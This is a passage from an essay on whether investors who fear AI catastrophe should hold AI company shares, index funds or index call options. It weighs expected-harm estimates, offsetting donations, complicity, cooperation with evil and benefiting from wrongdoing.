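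Parfit attacked the first premise because he thought an act could do real harm that nobody perceives. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, discusses a version of one of Parfit's cases, in which a thousand people each control a switch on a torture machine. Each switch adds too little current for the victim to notice, but together they cause agony. Kagan finds it hard to believe that an increase in pain can be bad if the victim cannot feel it. He argues that such a case is impossible, because if no switch ever changed how the victim felt, the victim would still report no pain after the thousandth.

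This dispute matters less for human extinction. Extinction either happens or does not, so a small investment can only make it very slightly more likely, rather than do everyone an unnoticeable amount of harm.

Kagan's main argument is about likelihood. Suppose a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever customers have bought 25. Most purchases have no effect on the number of chickens that farms raise, but a customer has a 1 in 25 chance of causing an order for 25 more. The expected effect is one chicken. If the butcher orders T chickens after every T purchases, the calculation is

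(1 / T) × T = 1

so the customer doesn't need to know T. Kagan allows an exception for special information. A customer who somehow knows that exactly 66 other people will buy a chicken that day, and that the butcher orders in multiples of 25, can buy one without causing any harm.

Kagan does not think that people are responsible for an equal share of whatever their group does. Suppose five people together save 25 lives when four could have saved them all. Equal shares would credit each person with five lives, although the fifth person's help changed nothing. That person might then wrongly think it better to join the group than to save someone else who would otherwise die. Gesang, in *Utilitarianism and Heuristics*, makes a related objection to estimating one person's climate harm by dividing their emissions by total emissions and multiplying the result by the total harm. Gesang says this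 is not an expected-utility analysis, because it ignores how likely the effects are.

The calculation for the index fund has the same weakness. It first estimates how much extra spending the saver's purchase causes, but then divides that by total spending and assigns the saver that fraction of the risk. This is accurate only if an extra dollar raises the risk by about as much as the average dollar does.

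### Buffers

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that we often know enough to reject the average effect per person as an estimate of one person's expected effect. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of every month. Richard always sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and a neighbour burns the rest. If sales ever exceeded 18,000, Richard would print 25,000 the next month. Buying a shirt could therefore trigger 5,000 more, but the chance that the buyer is one of exactly 18,001 is far below 1 in 5,000. The expected number of extra shirts printed per purchase is therefore close to zero rather than one.

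Budolfson calls the surplus a buffer and thinks real supply chains are full of them. He argues that even if one purchase of beef somehow raised the price of cattle by a cent, ranchers would hardly change their herds, because they tend to raise as many animals as their land and budget allow.

Hedden replies in *Consequentialism and Collective Action* that buffers only move the thresholds farther apart, so each purchase is less likely to cross one but has a larger effect if it does. The expected effect falls to nearly zero only for someone who knows roughly where the thresholds are and how many others will buy, as Richard's customer does. Norcross, who has also defended the expected-harm argument, likewise holds that such objections fail.

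Hedden adds that the expected effect can matter even if it is smaller than the average. If a chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating a hundred chickens, then buying one chicken does more harm than good even if it raises expected production by only a hundredth of a chicken. Likewise, an objector who thinks buffers absorb 99 percent of the average effect on a catastrophe still has to decide whether the convenience of an index fund justifies 0.00004 expected deaths.

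*When Is Inefficacy Objectionable* (2020) also discusses how many people would have to change their behaviour to get past a buffer. If everyone willing to change would still be too few, the group has no more reason to act than any one member. AI objectors could be in this position. If they own one dollar in ten thousand and their combined refusal would change nothing, they have no reason of this kind to refuse together either.

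### Which argument fits share prices?

Budolfson's argument depends on what we know about a particular market, so the answer may differ at each step between buying a share and causing a catastrophe.

Share prices usually move in steps of one cent, so they are a good example of triggers. In the earlier example with 2,500 investors, Alice's sale lowered the share price by 0.16 cents. On an exchange, a sale like hers might leave the price unchanged five times out of six and lower it by a full cent the sixth time, so the average fall would be about the same. Professional investors would provide a buffer if they always reversed the fall before the company raised money, but the evidence on how long price effects last does not support this.

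Budolfson's argument is stronger when applied to how a company responds to a slightly higher share price. The increase would change the company's decision only on a project almost exactly at break-even, and a company that already buys every chip it can get resembles the rancher whose land is full. But Hedden points out that a rancher who earns less this year has less capital next year, and that lower profits discourage newcomers. He thinks small acts may be most likely to have large effects by influencing investment decisions, and a company's share price affects its investment decisions more directly than the price of a steak affects a rancher's.

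Zhang's estimate of how much companies invest after an inflow already reflects whatever buffers those companies had. The largest AI companies may respond less, but an objector would need evidence before assuming they don't respond at all.

The last step, from spending to catastrophe, is the hardest. Nobody knows how much spending would produce a system that people cannot control, so an investor has none of the special information that would excuse Kagan's customer. But Kagan could state the average effect because the butcher needs to match orders to sales, so over time about one chicken arrives for each one sold. No similar rule links AI spending to the risk of extinction. The trigger argument therefore shows that a tiny contribution can do expected harm, but not that the harm is 0.004 deaths.

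### Helping without making a difference

The second premise, that a harm gives no reason against an act that makes no difference to it, also has critics. Nefsky (2016), in *The Problem of Collective Impact*, argues that someone can help bring about an outcome without determining whether it happens. She thinks many voters already believe this. They don't expect one ballot to decide the election, but they think voting makes some progress towards the result they want.

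*Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (Nefsky, 2023) uses another of Parfit's cases. Ten thousand people can each pour a pint of water into a cart, and the water will be shared among ten thousand thirsty men in the desert. One pint gives each man about a drop more, which is too little to feel. Nefsky tries to explain why adding a pint is still worthwhile.

Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, sets out Nefsky's view that an act of a certain kind could help to bring about an outcome if the outcome might fail to happen partly because too few people act that way, and might happen partly because enough people do. If the outcome is already certain, the act is superfluous. In Asker's example, passengers bail out a sinking ship with buckets, but infallible pumps will start just before it is too late. The ship will float whatever the passengers do,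 so no single bucket helps.

Professional investors might replace the money that objectors withdraw from AI companies. If they always replaced all of it, selling an index fund would be pointless. If they replaced only most of it, refusing to hold AI companies could help to slow the companies down, even if no single refusal ever stopped a data centre. The evidence on pass-through suggests that the replacement is incomplete.

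Nefsky thinks the resulting duty is what Kant called an imperfect duty. People who want to limit climate change should avoid driving and flying enough of the time, but no particular car journey has to be wrong. An objector with a similar duty might avoid AI companies' funding rounds, new share offerings and bonds, but keep a workplace pension that offers only an index fund.

It is hard to say how strong such a reason is. Asker argues that Nefsky's account fails a standard she sets for other theories, which is that the reason must be strong enough to outweigh small personal advantages in all the cases that concern her. Some philosophers think that any reason to contribute must be proportional to the contribution's expected benefit. If they are right, Nefsky's account gives an objector a reason to avoid the fund, but the objector still needs the expected-harm calculation to work out how strong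 that reason is.

### Paying to cancel the harm

Someone who accepts that a holding does a little harm could try to offset it, meaning to pay for something that prevents at least as much harm. A donor who subscribes to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, has published a method for working out the price:

1. Multiply the cost of the subscription by about 7, since a typical start-up is worth about 7 times its yearly revenue. In 2025 investors valued Anthropic at 36 times its revenue.
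2. Take 5 to 20 percent of the result, because a young company tends to raise about that fraction of its value and spend it.
3. Divide by the total that frontier AI companies were expected to spend in 2026, which the donor put at $66 billion.
4. Multiply by the cost of cancelling all the harm that AI companies do. The donor guessed 10 to 100 times what the AI safety community spends in a year, which is $30 million to $100 million.

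The donor's median estimate was 6 cents of harm for each dollar of subscription, but the average was 87 cents because the donor allowed for a small chance that the harm is much greater. An objector who cares about expected harm should use the average. The donor rounded it up to a dollar and decided to give $240 a year to match a $20 monthly subscription.

For an index fund, the extra AI spending from the pass-through replaces the first two steps. Based on the lowest and highest products of the donor's guesses, it would cost $0.3 billion to $10 billion a year to cancel all the harm. That range was for spending of $66 billion. If the harm grows in proportion to spending, cancelling it at $725 billion would cost up to about $110 billion a year. The table gives the donation that would offset $10,000 in an S&P 500 fund.

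| Cost of cancelling all the harm | Pass-through 0.1 cents | 1 cent | 10 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.3 billion | $0.001 | $0.01 | $0.14 |
| $10 billion | $0.05 | $0.46 | $4.60 |
| $110 billion | $0.50 | $5 | $50 |

These prices are suspiciously low. If $10 billion a year could remove a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, safety charities would prevent an expected death for every $125 they received. An objector who believed that should give those charities far more than $5, even without owning an index fund. The donor admits to having no clue what cancelling the harm would cost, and says money alone clearly cannot make AI safe.

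A saver could instead pay to prevent deaths from some other cause. If a health charity prevented one death for $5,000, offsetting 0.004 expected deaths would cost about $18, with a range of $2 to $180. Even $180 is still a small fraction of a $10,000 investment, and the saver has better evidence that the charity works.

The two ways of offsetting differ morally. If a donation to AI safety lowers the risk of extinction by as much as the holding raises it, nobody faces a greater risk. A donation to a health charity saves some people from malaria but leaves everyone, including them, at slightly greater risk from AI, so the investor imposes a risk on some people and compensates by helping others. Many people reject such a trade when the harm is certain, because they think saving two people doesn't make up for killing a stranger.

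The donor raises the possibility that people should obey a rule against doing harm even when they can offset it. An objector who accepts such a rule has to explain which risks it covers, since driving to work also puts strangers at risk and few people think that wrong. Another objection is that donating and keeping the fund are separate choices. The objector could donate and also sell the fund, so the donation justifies keeping it only if the objector could not or would not give the money otherwise.

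## Could holding AI shares be wrong even if it changes nothing?

In 2023 a contributor to *Ethical AI investments?* sold their shares in Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta after watching an interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and well-known writer on AI risk. They did not expect the sale to slow AI down, but they did not want to invest in the end of humanity. Another contributor saw little practical reason to sell, but agreed that profiting from actions that might destroy humanity seems wrong in a way that its consequences don't fully explain.

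People who feel this way need arguments that would hold even if the pass-through were zero. They could say that an owner of AI shares takes part in a wrong, helps with it, gains from it, or in effect decides for many other investors at once. These arguments lead to different verdicts on four holdings: a stake bought in a developer's private funding round, a single Anthropic share bought on the stock exchange, an S&P 500 index fund, and Wei Dai's call option on the S&P 500.

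### Joining in

Participants in a large wrong can often say truthfully that it would have happened without them. Christopher Kutz, a philosopher of law at Berkeley, thinks this should not excuse them. An objector could apply his theory to AI like this:

1. AI companies wrong everyone by exposing them to a grave risk.
2. Anyone who intentionally takes part in a wrong is accountable for it, however little difference their part makes.
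3. Someone who owns AI shares intentionally takes part in what AI companies do.
4. Therefore that person is accountable for the risk.

Kutz calls the second premise the Complicity Principle, as Pauer-Studer explains in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (2018). The principle conflicts with the common view that people answer for a harm only if they made a difference to it. *Does Kutz's Theory of Joint Action Attribute Responsibility to Shareowners?* (Smith 2014) illustrates the idea with a relay team. If one runner drops the baton and the officials disqualify the team, all four runners have to answer for the result, although most people will judge the one who dropped it more harshly.

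Kutz argues that people take part in what a group does when they act intending to do their part in it. If you buy the wine and a friend buys the cheese, both purchases make sense as parts of a picnic. People can have this intention without wanting the group to succeed. In one of Kutz's cases, an engineer designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that they end up in land mines as well as in consumer goods. He may dislike the land mines, but he still takes part by continuing to work with the company. In another, Miriam, a pacifist, does research that the US Defense Department pays for and will probably use in weapons. She says that she only works in the lab, but Kutz replies that her work there makes sense only as part of the department's project.

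The wrong described in the first premise is exposing people to the risk of a catastrophe. AI companies do that by building the systems, so the argument applies to them even though they do not intend one.

In *Complicity, Conspiracy, and Shareholder Liability* (2000), Kutz applied the theory to shareholders. He did not think they do anything wrong by buying shares. But he thought that if a company causes damage by accident and cannot pay for all of it, its shareholders owe the rest in proportion to their holdings. Suppose an AI company worth $1 trillion causes $3 trillion of damage and can pay only $1 trillion. Someone with $1,000 of its shares, a billionth of the company, would owe $2,000. Under ordinary company law, that person could lose only the $1,000.

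Kutz's theory therefore doesn't fully support the objection to owning AI shares. Under it, shareholders owe repairs after an accident, and Smith notes that it concerns what people have already done, not what they may do later. Nobody could make repairs after an extinction. If a smaller disaster left victims, an objector who accepts Kutz's view should expect to pay them, but that is different from a duty not to own the shares.

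Smith thinks Kutz is wrong even about the repairs, because most shareholders don't intentionally take part in the companies they own. An index investor cannot exclude individual companies. Trustees choose the funds for many pension savers, who may be unable to find out what they hold, and Singapore requires its citizens to put part of their salary into a state investment fund. Smith guesses that fewer than a quarter of investors try to evaluate a company's plans. Owning shares also gives a saver little role in the company. Fund managers usually cast the votes, often on the advice of a consultant, and American boards are generally free to ignore shareholder resolutions. Smith concludes that shareholders intentionally take part in the stock market, which rewards profits however companies earn them. On this view, they are responsible for their gains there but not for each company's actions.

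This is true of careless savers, and also of people who have read about AI risk and know what an S&P 500 fund contains, because knowing about something is different from intending to be part of it. A commuter may know that the railway buys electricity from a coal plant without taking part in coal mining.

Pauer-Studer raises the harder problem of who gets to describe what a person is doing. People who fear blame tend to choose a flattering description. Kutz assumes that Miriam could not sincerely believe hers, but Pauer-Studer answers that some people deceive themselves comfortably. She would ask whether the description makes sense given the aims and rules of the institution the person works in. Her theory is about professional roles, but an investor can adapt the test by asking whether the purchase would still have a point without the AI companies. An index saver would keep saving if S&P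 removed Nvidia and Microsoft, so "I am only saving for retirement" is a fair description. It would not be fair for the Anthropic shareholder, whose purchase makes sense only as a stake in Anthropic. The investor in a private round also chose to fund the developer. Wei Dai would have preferred a broader index than the S&P 500 for his call option, so he was not trying to own part of any AI company, although he did want to gain from what they build.

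Some philosophers think complicity requires more than intention. Lepora and Goodin (2017), in *On complicity and compromise*, define it as a secondary contribution to someone else's wrong that is, or could be, causal. People who carry out a wrong together are more than complicit, because each is fully responsible for it. Those whose involvement has no causal effect fall short of complicity. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an online summary of their 2013 book, calls them "shady non-contributors", who may still deserve some other kind of criticism.

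If a holding changes nothing and could not have changed anything, its owner is at worst a shady non-contributor. The buyer of an index call is in that position when the seller already owns the shares and never needs to hedge. But many holdings that change nothing could have had an effect. An index saver whose purchase happened to have no effect could instead have bought just before a company sold new shares, so the purchase was of a kind that can contribute.

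Lepora and Goodin also think complicity comes in degrees. A contribution counts for more if it is close to the wrong, if the contributor cannot reverse it, or if it is frequent. The review *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin* adds two more factors, how essential and how central the contribution is. An investor in a private round is more complicit by most of these measures, because the money goes straight to the developer and the investor cannot get it back from the company. Someone who buys one Anthropic share can sell it the next day, which will undo most of any effect on the price. Monthly pension contributions are frequent, but they are far from the wrong and no single one is essential.

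### Cooperation with evil

Catholic moral theologians have worked on similar questions for centuries, under the name of cooperation with evil. They separate formal cooperation, in which the helper shares the wrongdoer's intention, from material cooperation, in which the helper does something useful to the wrongdoer without sharing it. Someone who holds a ladder for a burglar in exchange for a share of the loot cooperates formally. A shopkeeper who sold the burglar the ladder cooperated at most materially. Applied to AI, the argument runs as follows:

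1. Formal cooperation in a wrong is always wrong.
2. Material cooperation is wrong unless the helper has a good enough reason. The graver the wrong and the closer the help, the better the reason must be.
3. Creating a risk of human extinction is among the gravest wrongs.
4. Owning AI shares is cooperation, and the convenience of owning them is not a good enough reason.

The second premise follows Alphonsus Liguori, an eighteenth-century Italian bishop. He also required that the helper's act be innocent in itself and that the helper have a good motive. Saving for old age usually meets both conditions, so the dispute is mostly about how strong the saver's reason is and how distant the help is from the wrongdoing.

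| Holding | Kind of cooperation | Distance from the wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Private round | Formal if the investor wants the developer to build frontier AI as it plans to, otherwise material | Close, since the money pays for the work |
| One Anthropic share | Material, unless the buyer wants to support the company's plans | Remote, since another investor receives the money |
| Index fund | Material | More remote, since a manager buys about five hundred companies by rule |
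| Index call | Material, if it helps at all | Most remote, since the seller may never buy shares |

An investor who joins a private round to make the developer more cautious does not share its intention, and that aim could be a serious reason for cooperating materially. Wei Dai's worry about appearing to approve of Anthropic still applies to such an investor. Theologians discuss that worry separately, as a question of whether an innocent act misleads other people into doing wrong.

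The third premise raises the largest difficulty. If the reason for helping has to grow with the gravity of the wrong, then an extinction risk seems to forbid even very remote help. Paying taxes to a government that buys AI services would need an extraordinary reason, and so would selling sandwiches near Nvidia's offices. Theologians avoid this result by requiring much less of remote helpers, and they also consider whether the wrong would have happened anyway. But they have no formula for weighing distance against gravity, and most of their examples involve a wrong whose size people can see. A more remote investment can also have a larger effect. The call option is further from the AI companies than the fund is, but in a boom it leads to more buying of their shares.

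The US bishops have turned the doctrine into investment guidelines. *Investing in the Light of Faith* (2023), a guide to those guidelines, lists two ways to avoid harm: refusing to invest in companies whose products or policies conflict with Catholic moral teaching or the bishops' own statements, and selling shares in any that turn out to do so. The concern behind both is unacceptable forms of cooperation with evil. A Catholic objector would have to show that developing frontier AI conflicts with that teaching. Someone outside the church could apply the same reasoning to their own list of wrongs.

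Both strategies apply to individual companies, but the holder of an ordinary index fund cannot refuse just one. The saver has to choose a fund that leaves out the offending companies or defend holding the whole fund as remote material cooperation. Index providers have made the first option easier. S&P publishes a version of the S&P 500 that excludes companies in conflict with the bishops' guidelines, but it has included Microsoft and Nvidia, so it would not satisfy someone who objects to AI.

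A saver with no other pension plan has a stronger reason to keep the fund than someone who could switch in an afternoon, because that saver would have to give up retirement savings to avoid a very distant connection. The doctrine is useful to an objector mainly because it takes account of this difference. Avoiding evil is also only part of the subject. After discussing cooperation, *Morally Responsible Investing* (Capizzi, Grabowski and colleagues, 2024) covers doing good and being a virtuous steward of wealth.

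### Gaining from someone else's wrong

Suppose that a farmer illegally diverts a stream to water his own land. Some of the water also reaches a neighbour's dry field, and her harvest doubles, while a family downstream loses its crop. She had no part in the diversion, but many people would think it wrong for her to learn what happened and keep the whole gain. An investor may be in a similar position:

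1. AI companies wrong everyone by exposing them to a grave risk.
2. Someone who knowingly keeps a gain from a wrong owes something to its victims, even if they did not cause it.
3. Part of the return on AI shares is a gain from this wrong.
4. Therefore an owner of AI shares owes something to everyone the companies endanger.

Daniel Butt defends a version of the second premise in *On Benefiting from Injustice* (2007), arguing that people who sincerely condemn an injustice should not be content to benefit from it while its victims go uncompensated. In *Benefiting from the Wrongdoing of Others* (2014), Robert Goodin and Christian Barry look especially at gains that nobody can simply hand back, and argue that someone who only benefited can still have duties as a result. These philosophers mostly discuss people who benefit without asking to. An objector who buys shares hoping to gain has less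 of an excuse than the farmer's neighbour.

The premise cannot cover every gain that depends on a wrong. A surgeon who treats gunshot victims earns money because of crime, and nobody thinks she should give up her salary. But she is paid to undo some of the harm, whereas a shareholder's gain is part of the wrongdoer's profits. The fund's supermarket shares are harder to classify. If AI makes warehouses cheaper to run, some of the gain goes to supermarket shareholders who own no AI shares, and some to anyone who buys groceries. If every such gain created a debt, nearly everyone would owe something to nearly everyone else.

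A more basic doubt concerns the first premise, because no catastrophe has happened. A drunk driver who gets through a village without hitting anyone has still done something wrong. John Oberdiek argues in *Imposing Risk* (2017) that exposing people to a risk can wrong them even if it never harms them, because it takes away safe options. If he is right, AI companies are already wronging people. But it's less clear that the driver owes the villagers money, and still less clear that a passenger who got home sooner does.

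No company could afford to compensate everyone for the risk. Under the earlier assumptions of a 1 percent chance each year that AI kills everyone and a value of $10 million for each life, each person would need $100,000 a year. The total would be $800 trillion a year, several times the value of everything the world produces in that time. At most, an investor could have a duty to give up the gain. If AI shares doubled and other prices stayed the same, $10,000 in an S&P 500 fund with a third in AI companies would gain $3,333. Perhaps half of that would come from the dangerous work, since Microsoft and Amazon have other businesses, so the investor would owe about $1,700.

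The private stake still ranks worst of the four holdings, since an early investment in a successful developer can grow a hundredfold and nearly all of the gain comes from frontier AI. But the call now looks worse than the index fund. Its buyer chose it to pay off if AI makes share prices soar, and if the S&P 500 reaches 20,000 for that reason, most of the $1 million from one contract is a gain from AI. The buyer might object that the call is insurance in case AI makes their job and savings worth much less. A payout that only replaced those losses would leave them no gain to give up. The next section covers whether insurance or a donation can justify profiting from AI companies.

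Smith denies that shareholders take part in each company's wrongs but reaches a similar position. Smith says that shareholders who benefit from a wrong are still connected to it and should help put it right. On this view, an objector may own the index fund but may not treat all of its profits as their own.

### Choosing as if for everyone

In *Ethical AI investments?*, one contributor compared ignoring the effect of a small purchase to saying that it is fine to vote for Hitler because one vote is unlikely to swing the election. The argument behind the comparison may be this:

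1. Many investors who fear AI face the same choice and reason about it in similar ways.
2. When people's choices are linked like this, each should choose what would be best if they all chose it.
3. If all of them refused to hold AI shares, AI companies would have less money.
4. Therefore each of them should refuse.

The second premise is easiest to accept for exact copies. Suppose you and your duplicate sit in separate rooms, and each of you can either take $1 or give $10 to the other. Your duplicate will make the same choice as you, so it seems sensible to give. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning superrationality. Functional decision theory, which some AI safety researchers favour, is a related but more formal theory. Its supporters say that people should choose as though they were also choosing for everyone who reasons the same way.

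The contributor who worked out the $500 estimate for Microsoft rejected the comparison. A vote for Hitler benefits the voter only if they want a Nazi government, whereas someone who buys Nvidia shares expects to end up with more money to use. The contributor also did not accept that we should multiply the effect of a choice several times over because similar people will probably make the same one. The cases also differ because professional investors tend to sell when you buy a share, whereas nobody votes against a candidate because you voted for him.

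Many people would condemn a vote for Hitler even in a district he was certain to lose, because the voter chose to side with him. The comparison may therefore support the argument about joining in better than the one about linked choices.

Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who has spent heavily on AI safety, invested in Anthropic's first round. He often hears people ask why someone who worries about AI invests in it. He thinks this criticism is usually unfair, because Anthropic would have raised the money elsewhere, but he admitted that it is fair if one thinks in terms of policies for people like himself. He cited Wei Dai's refusal to invest as evidence and noted that his own approach resembled that of Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who invested in the same round.

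Wei Dai said he was too confused about how to apply such decision theories in practice to rely on them, and mostly used ordinary game theory and common-sense ethics. His best guess was that human choices have very little of the link the argument requires. People differ in how much risk they will accept, what they believe about AI and which moral rules they follow, so the only people whose choices match his in the right way may be copies of himself in other possible universes. Another reader argued that if you refuse to own AI shares only because you believe in this decision theory, you can at most expect your choice to be linked to those of other people who believe in it too.

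Tallinn and Moskovitz may well have behaved alike because they had similar friends, advisers and worries. That correlation doesn't mean Moskovitz would have stayed out if Tallinn had. The point is even clearer for index savers. Millions of them hold the same fund because their employers chose it as the default, so if one saver thinks hard about AI and leaves, we can infer almost nothing about what the others will do.

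Even a strong link would change less than it seems to. Suppose the decisions of 100,000 savers with $10,000 each were perfectly linked. On the earlier central estimate, each holding causes about 0.004 expected deaths, which adds roughly one chance in two trillion to any particular person's risk of dying. All 100,000 together would add one chance in twenty million. At $10 million per life, a purely selfish saver should give up about 50 cents for a policy under which they all refuse. A saver who cares about everyone equally has to count the costs to the other 99,999 savers as well as the lives, so the costs and the expected deaths are both 100,000 times larger, and the answer is the same as for one person acting alone.

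The link would matter more if other investors could fully absorb one person's sale but not a whole group's. It might then matter least for Wei Dai's call, since very few objectors would think of buying a five-year option. It could matter most for the private round. Anthropic had invited people from a small community, and if they had all refused, the company might have struggled to recruit, whatever other investors did. People in a group that small can also talk to each other and agree on what to do, which does not require any special theory of choice.

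Some people ask "what if everyone did that?" without claiming that anyone's choice is linked to theirs. The answer depends on how they describe the act. If everyone stopped saving through index funds, supermarkets and hospitals would lose capital along with AI companies, which could be worse than the present arrangement. But an objector should welcome it if everyone stopped giving extra money to AI developers. Buying an S&P 500 fund fits both descriptions, and the question doesn't settle which one to use.

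### Can anyone keep out?

Defenders of index funds often say that nobody can avoid every connection with AI companies, because those companies are part of society. One contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people concerned about AI discuss their giving, compared owning an index fund with being a vegan who accepts post from a meat-eating courier.

This is a good reply to someone who thinks that any contact is wrong. *The social creation of morality and complicity in collective harms* discusses the same worry about climate change, factory farming and economies that depend on inhuman labour, since almost everyone has some part in these. But the comparison with the courier is weak. The vegan pays for the delivery of letters, and what the courier eats is up to the courier, whereas an index saver owns a claim on the profits from AI itself. A closer comparison is a vegan whose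 pension fund owns slaughterhouses, and many vegans would want to change that if they could. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that the S&P 500 is far from neutral and that funds with less exposure to AI are easy to buy.

How far the excuse goes therefore depends on what choices the saver had. Smith considers Aristotle's view that an action is involuntary, and so excused, only if it results from ignorance or compulsion. Nearly every investor who picks an index fund could have picked something else, so the choice is voluntary in this strict sense. A Singaporean whose savings must by law go into a state fund is closer to acting under duress.

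Critics of selling also accuse objectors of inconsistency, with some justification. A contributor to *Ethical AI investments?* noted that Nvidia profits directly when someone buys a computer with its parts, whereas buying its shares helps it only through a long chain of small effects. A $20 monthly subscription to Claude brings Anthropic $240 a year, while investing $10,000 in an S&P 500 fund leads all AI companies combined to spend about $30 more, once. Anthropic has to spend money to provide the subscription, so the gap is smaller than those figures suggest. But an objector who sells the fund because of its effects and keeps the subscription has probably started with the less effective step.

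The same contributor thought that selling AI shares resembled the "Copenhagen interpretation of ethics", a joking name, borrowed from quantum physics, for the belief that anyone who gets involved with a problem is to blame for it, even if they made it no worse or slightly better. For example, someone who pays homeless people a little for an odd job may attract more criticism than someone who walks past them. Another reader objected that the label fits only when the person has not added to the problem, and that it is reasonable to criticise people for contributing a little.

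That reader is right about the objection to causing harm, because the estimates of pass-through are small but above zero. The charge of confusing contact with contribution has more force against the argument about joining in, which is supposed to hold even if pass-through is zero. To answer it, the objector has to explain what the shareholder does beyond having some connection to the problem. A journalist who interviews Anthropic's managers has closer contact with the company than any index saver but takes no part in its work. An investor who joins a private round does take part, by choosing the project and funding it. Index savers do little that fits that description, so the charge is strongest in the case that most savers face.

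A related complaint is that if refusing to hold AI shares protects nobody and leaves objectors poorer, they seem to care more about their own moral record than about the people in danger. Philosophers of investment have made similar arguments. William Irvine's *The Ethics of Investing* (1987) rejected the rule that it is wrong to invest in a company simply because the company does wrong, and held that it matters more whether the investor enables the wrong. Robert Larmer disputed Irvine's analysis in 1997, and Avery Kolers's *Ethical Investing* (2001) continued the debate about when participation is permissible. Joakim Sandberg's *The Ethics of Investing: Making Money or Making a Difference?* (2008) found appeals to the investor's moral purity unconvincing, and argued that the case for ethical investing should rest on its effects on companies.

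The complaint is fair when made about someone who sells, feels innocent and stops thinking about AI. It is less fair when made about people who expect ownership to change them. The bias that Wei Dai feared in himself doesn't depend on the share price. It is strongest for a large private stake and quite strong for a call option like his. A saver with a third of an ordinary pension in AI companies also has some reason to hope they prosper, but the other two thirds would suffer if AI went badly wrong.

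## Do insurance or donations justify profiting from AI companies?

Some objectors accept that owning AI shares does a little harm, or that gaining from them is wrong in some way, but still think they have a good enough reason to own them. They may want protection in case AI takes their job, or they may plan to donate the profits to AI safety work and expect to have the most to give when AI is advancing fastest. Either plan gives them a reason to want AI companies to do well, which can affect how they judge those companies.

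### Insurance against being left behind

If AI can do most jobs more cheaply than people, those who live on a salary lose it, while the owners of AI companies gain. When Wei Dai bought his calls, he had the broader worry that if property still matters after AGI, people with money will have more influence over what happens next, and objectors who refused all exposure to AI would have less influence.

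Whether the insurance pays depends on how AI turns out.

| Future | Would the objector need the money? | Would an index fund or call pay? |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes most jobs and listed companies keep the profits | Yes | Both pay |
| AI takes most jobs, but competition passes the savings on to customers | Yes, though prices are lower | The fund gains little, the call probably nothing |
| AI takes most jobs and the profits go to a government or to companies outside the index | Yes | Little or nothing |
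| AI disappoints | No, the job survives | The fund may fall and the call expires worthless |
| Share prices soar and a catastrophe follows within months | There is little time to spend it | Both pay, perhaps too late |
| AI kills everyone before prices rise | No | Neither |

So the insurance works in only one of the three futures in which the objector loses a job and survives, and it does nothing about the catastrophe the objector worries about most.

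The size of the payout matters too. Suppose AI shares rise sevenfold and other shares stay flat. A $100,000 investment in an S&P 500 fund, 30 percent of it in AI companies, would grow to $280,000, and the $180,000 gain would replace three years of a $60,000 salary. The same rise would take the index from its early December 2026 level of about 7,400 to about 20,700, where one of Wei Dai's call contracts would pay about $1.07 million, or nearly 18 years of that salary. For someone with small savings, the call is much better insurance than the fund.

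But the policy also puts other people at risk. On the earlier assumptions, the hedging behind one call contract adds about $170 to AI spending on the first day, which causes roughly 0.02 expected deaths, or about $190,000 of harm at $10 million a life. An objector who believes those figures cannot easily defend exposing strangers to that risk to protect their own income. Donating about $100 to an effective health charity would prevent as many deaths and add little to a $7,800 premium, though not everyone thinks such a donation makes up for the risk.

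The argument about influence is weaker for ordinary savers than for billionaires, who have more to lose by staying out. If objectors own one dollar in 10,000 and hold no AI shares during that sevenfold rise in their price, they end up with one dollar in 28,000. Neither fraction would give them much say over the future, and each objector would lose even less influence than the group.

### Investing in order to give

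Jaan Tallinn's policy is to invest in AI start-ups and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He argues that the founders could raise the money without him, that he gives more when he is richer, and that his giving is needed more if AI advances quickly. He does not find it obvious that the world would be better if he had declined to invest in Anthropic.

An index investor could copy this policy on a small scale. Investing $10,000 in an S&P 500 fund would cause about $30 of extra AI spending, and if AI shares doubled, the investor would gain about $3,000 from them. Donating the whole gain would give $100 to safety for every dollar of AI spending, with a range of $10 to $1,000. At $100, the plan would do more good than harm if a dollar spent on safety did more than a hundredth as much good as a dollar of AI spending did harm. If AI shares did not rise, the investor would still have caused the spending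 but would have no gain to donate. Only the return above that of a fund without AI counts in the plan's favour, because the investor could have earned and donated the rest without owning AI shares.

The sums available to donate are larger in a private round, but the company has the investor's money for years before any charity does. Investors valued Anthropic at $1 billion in 2021 and at nearly $1.5 trillion when it listed in 2026. Later share sales diluted the first investors' stakes, but they could probably still give away hundreds of dollars for each dollar they invested. Until the listing, though, they could sell only if they found a private buyer. Tallinn admitted that this illiquidity limits his giving and that his policy does not work well if AI becomes dangerous very soon. Owners of listed funds or index calls avoid this problem because they can sell on any trading day.

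Gains from AI companies can also end up somewhere other than charity. Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent donor to work on AI risk, ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which put $500 million into Anthropic. After FTX collapsed, its stake sold for $884 million, and the money went to repay customers (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Takvim's *Anthropic kurucuları hisselerinin yüzde 80'ini ayırdı!* (2026) reports that these pledges are not legally binding and that the founders can withdraw them, according to the company's listing documents. Anthropic also announced that it would put 5 percent of its shares into a "public benefit fund". A law professor explained in Marketplace's *Anthropic and Elon Musk announced big philanthropic plans. But who benefits?* (2026) that the fund need not give anything away because it is a company,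 not a charity.

Savers who only promise themselves they will donate can change their minds even more easily. They can prevent this by putting the shares into a donor-advised fund, an account that belongs to a charity but lets the donor suggest where the money goes.

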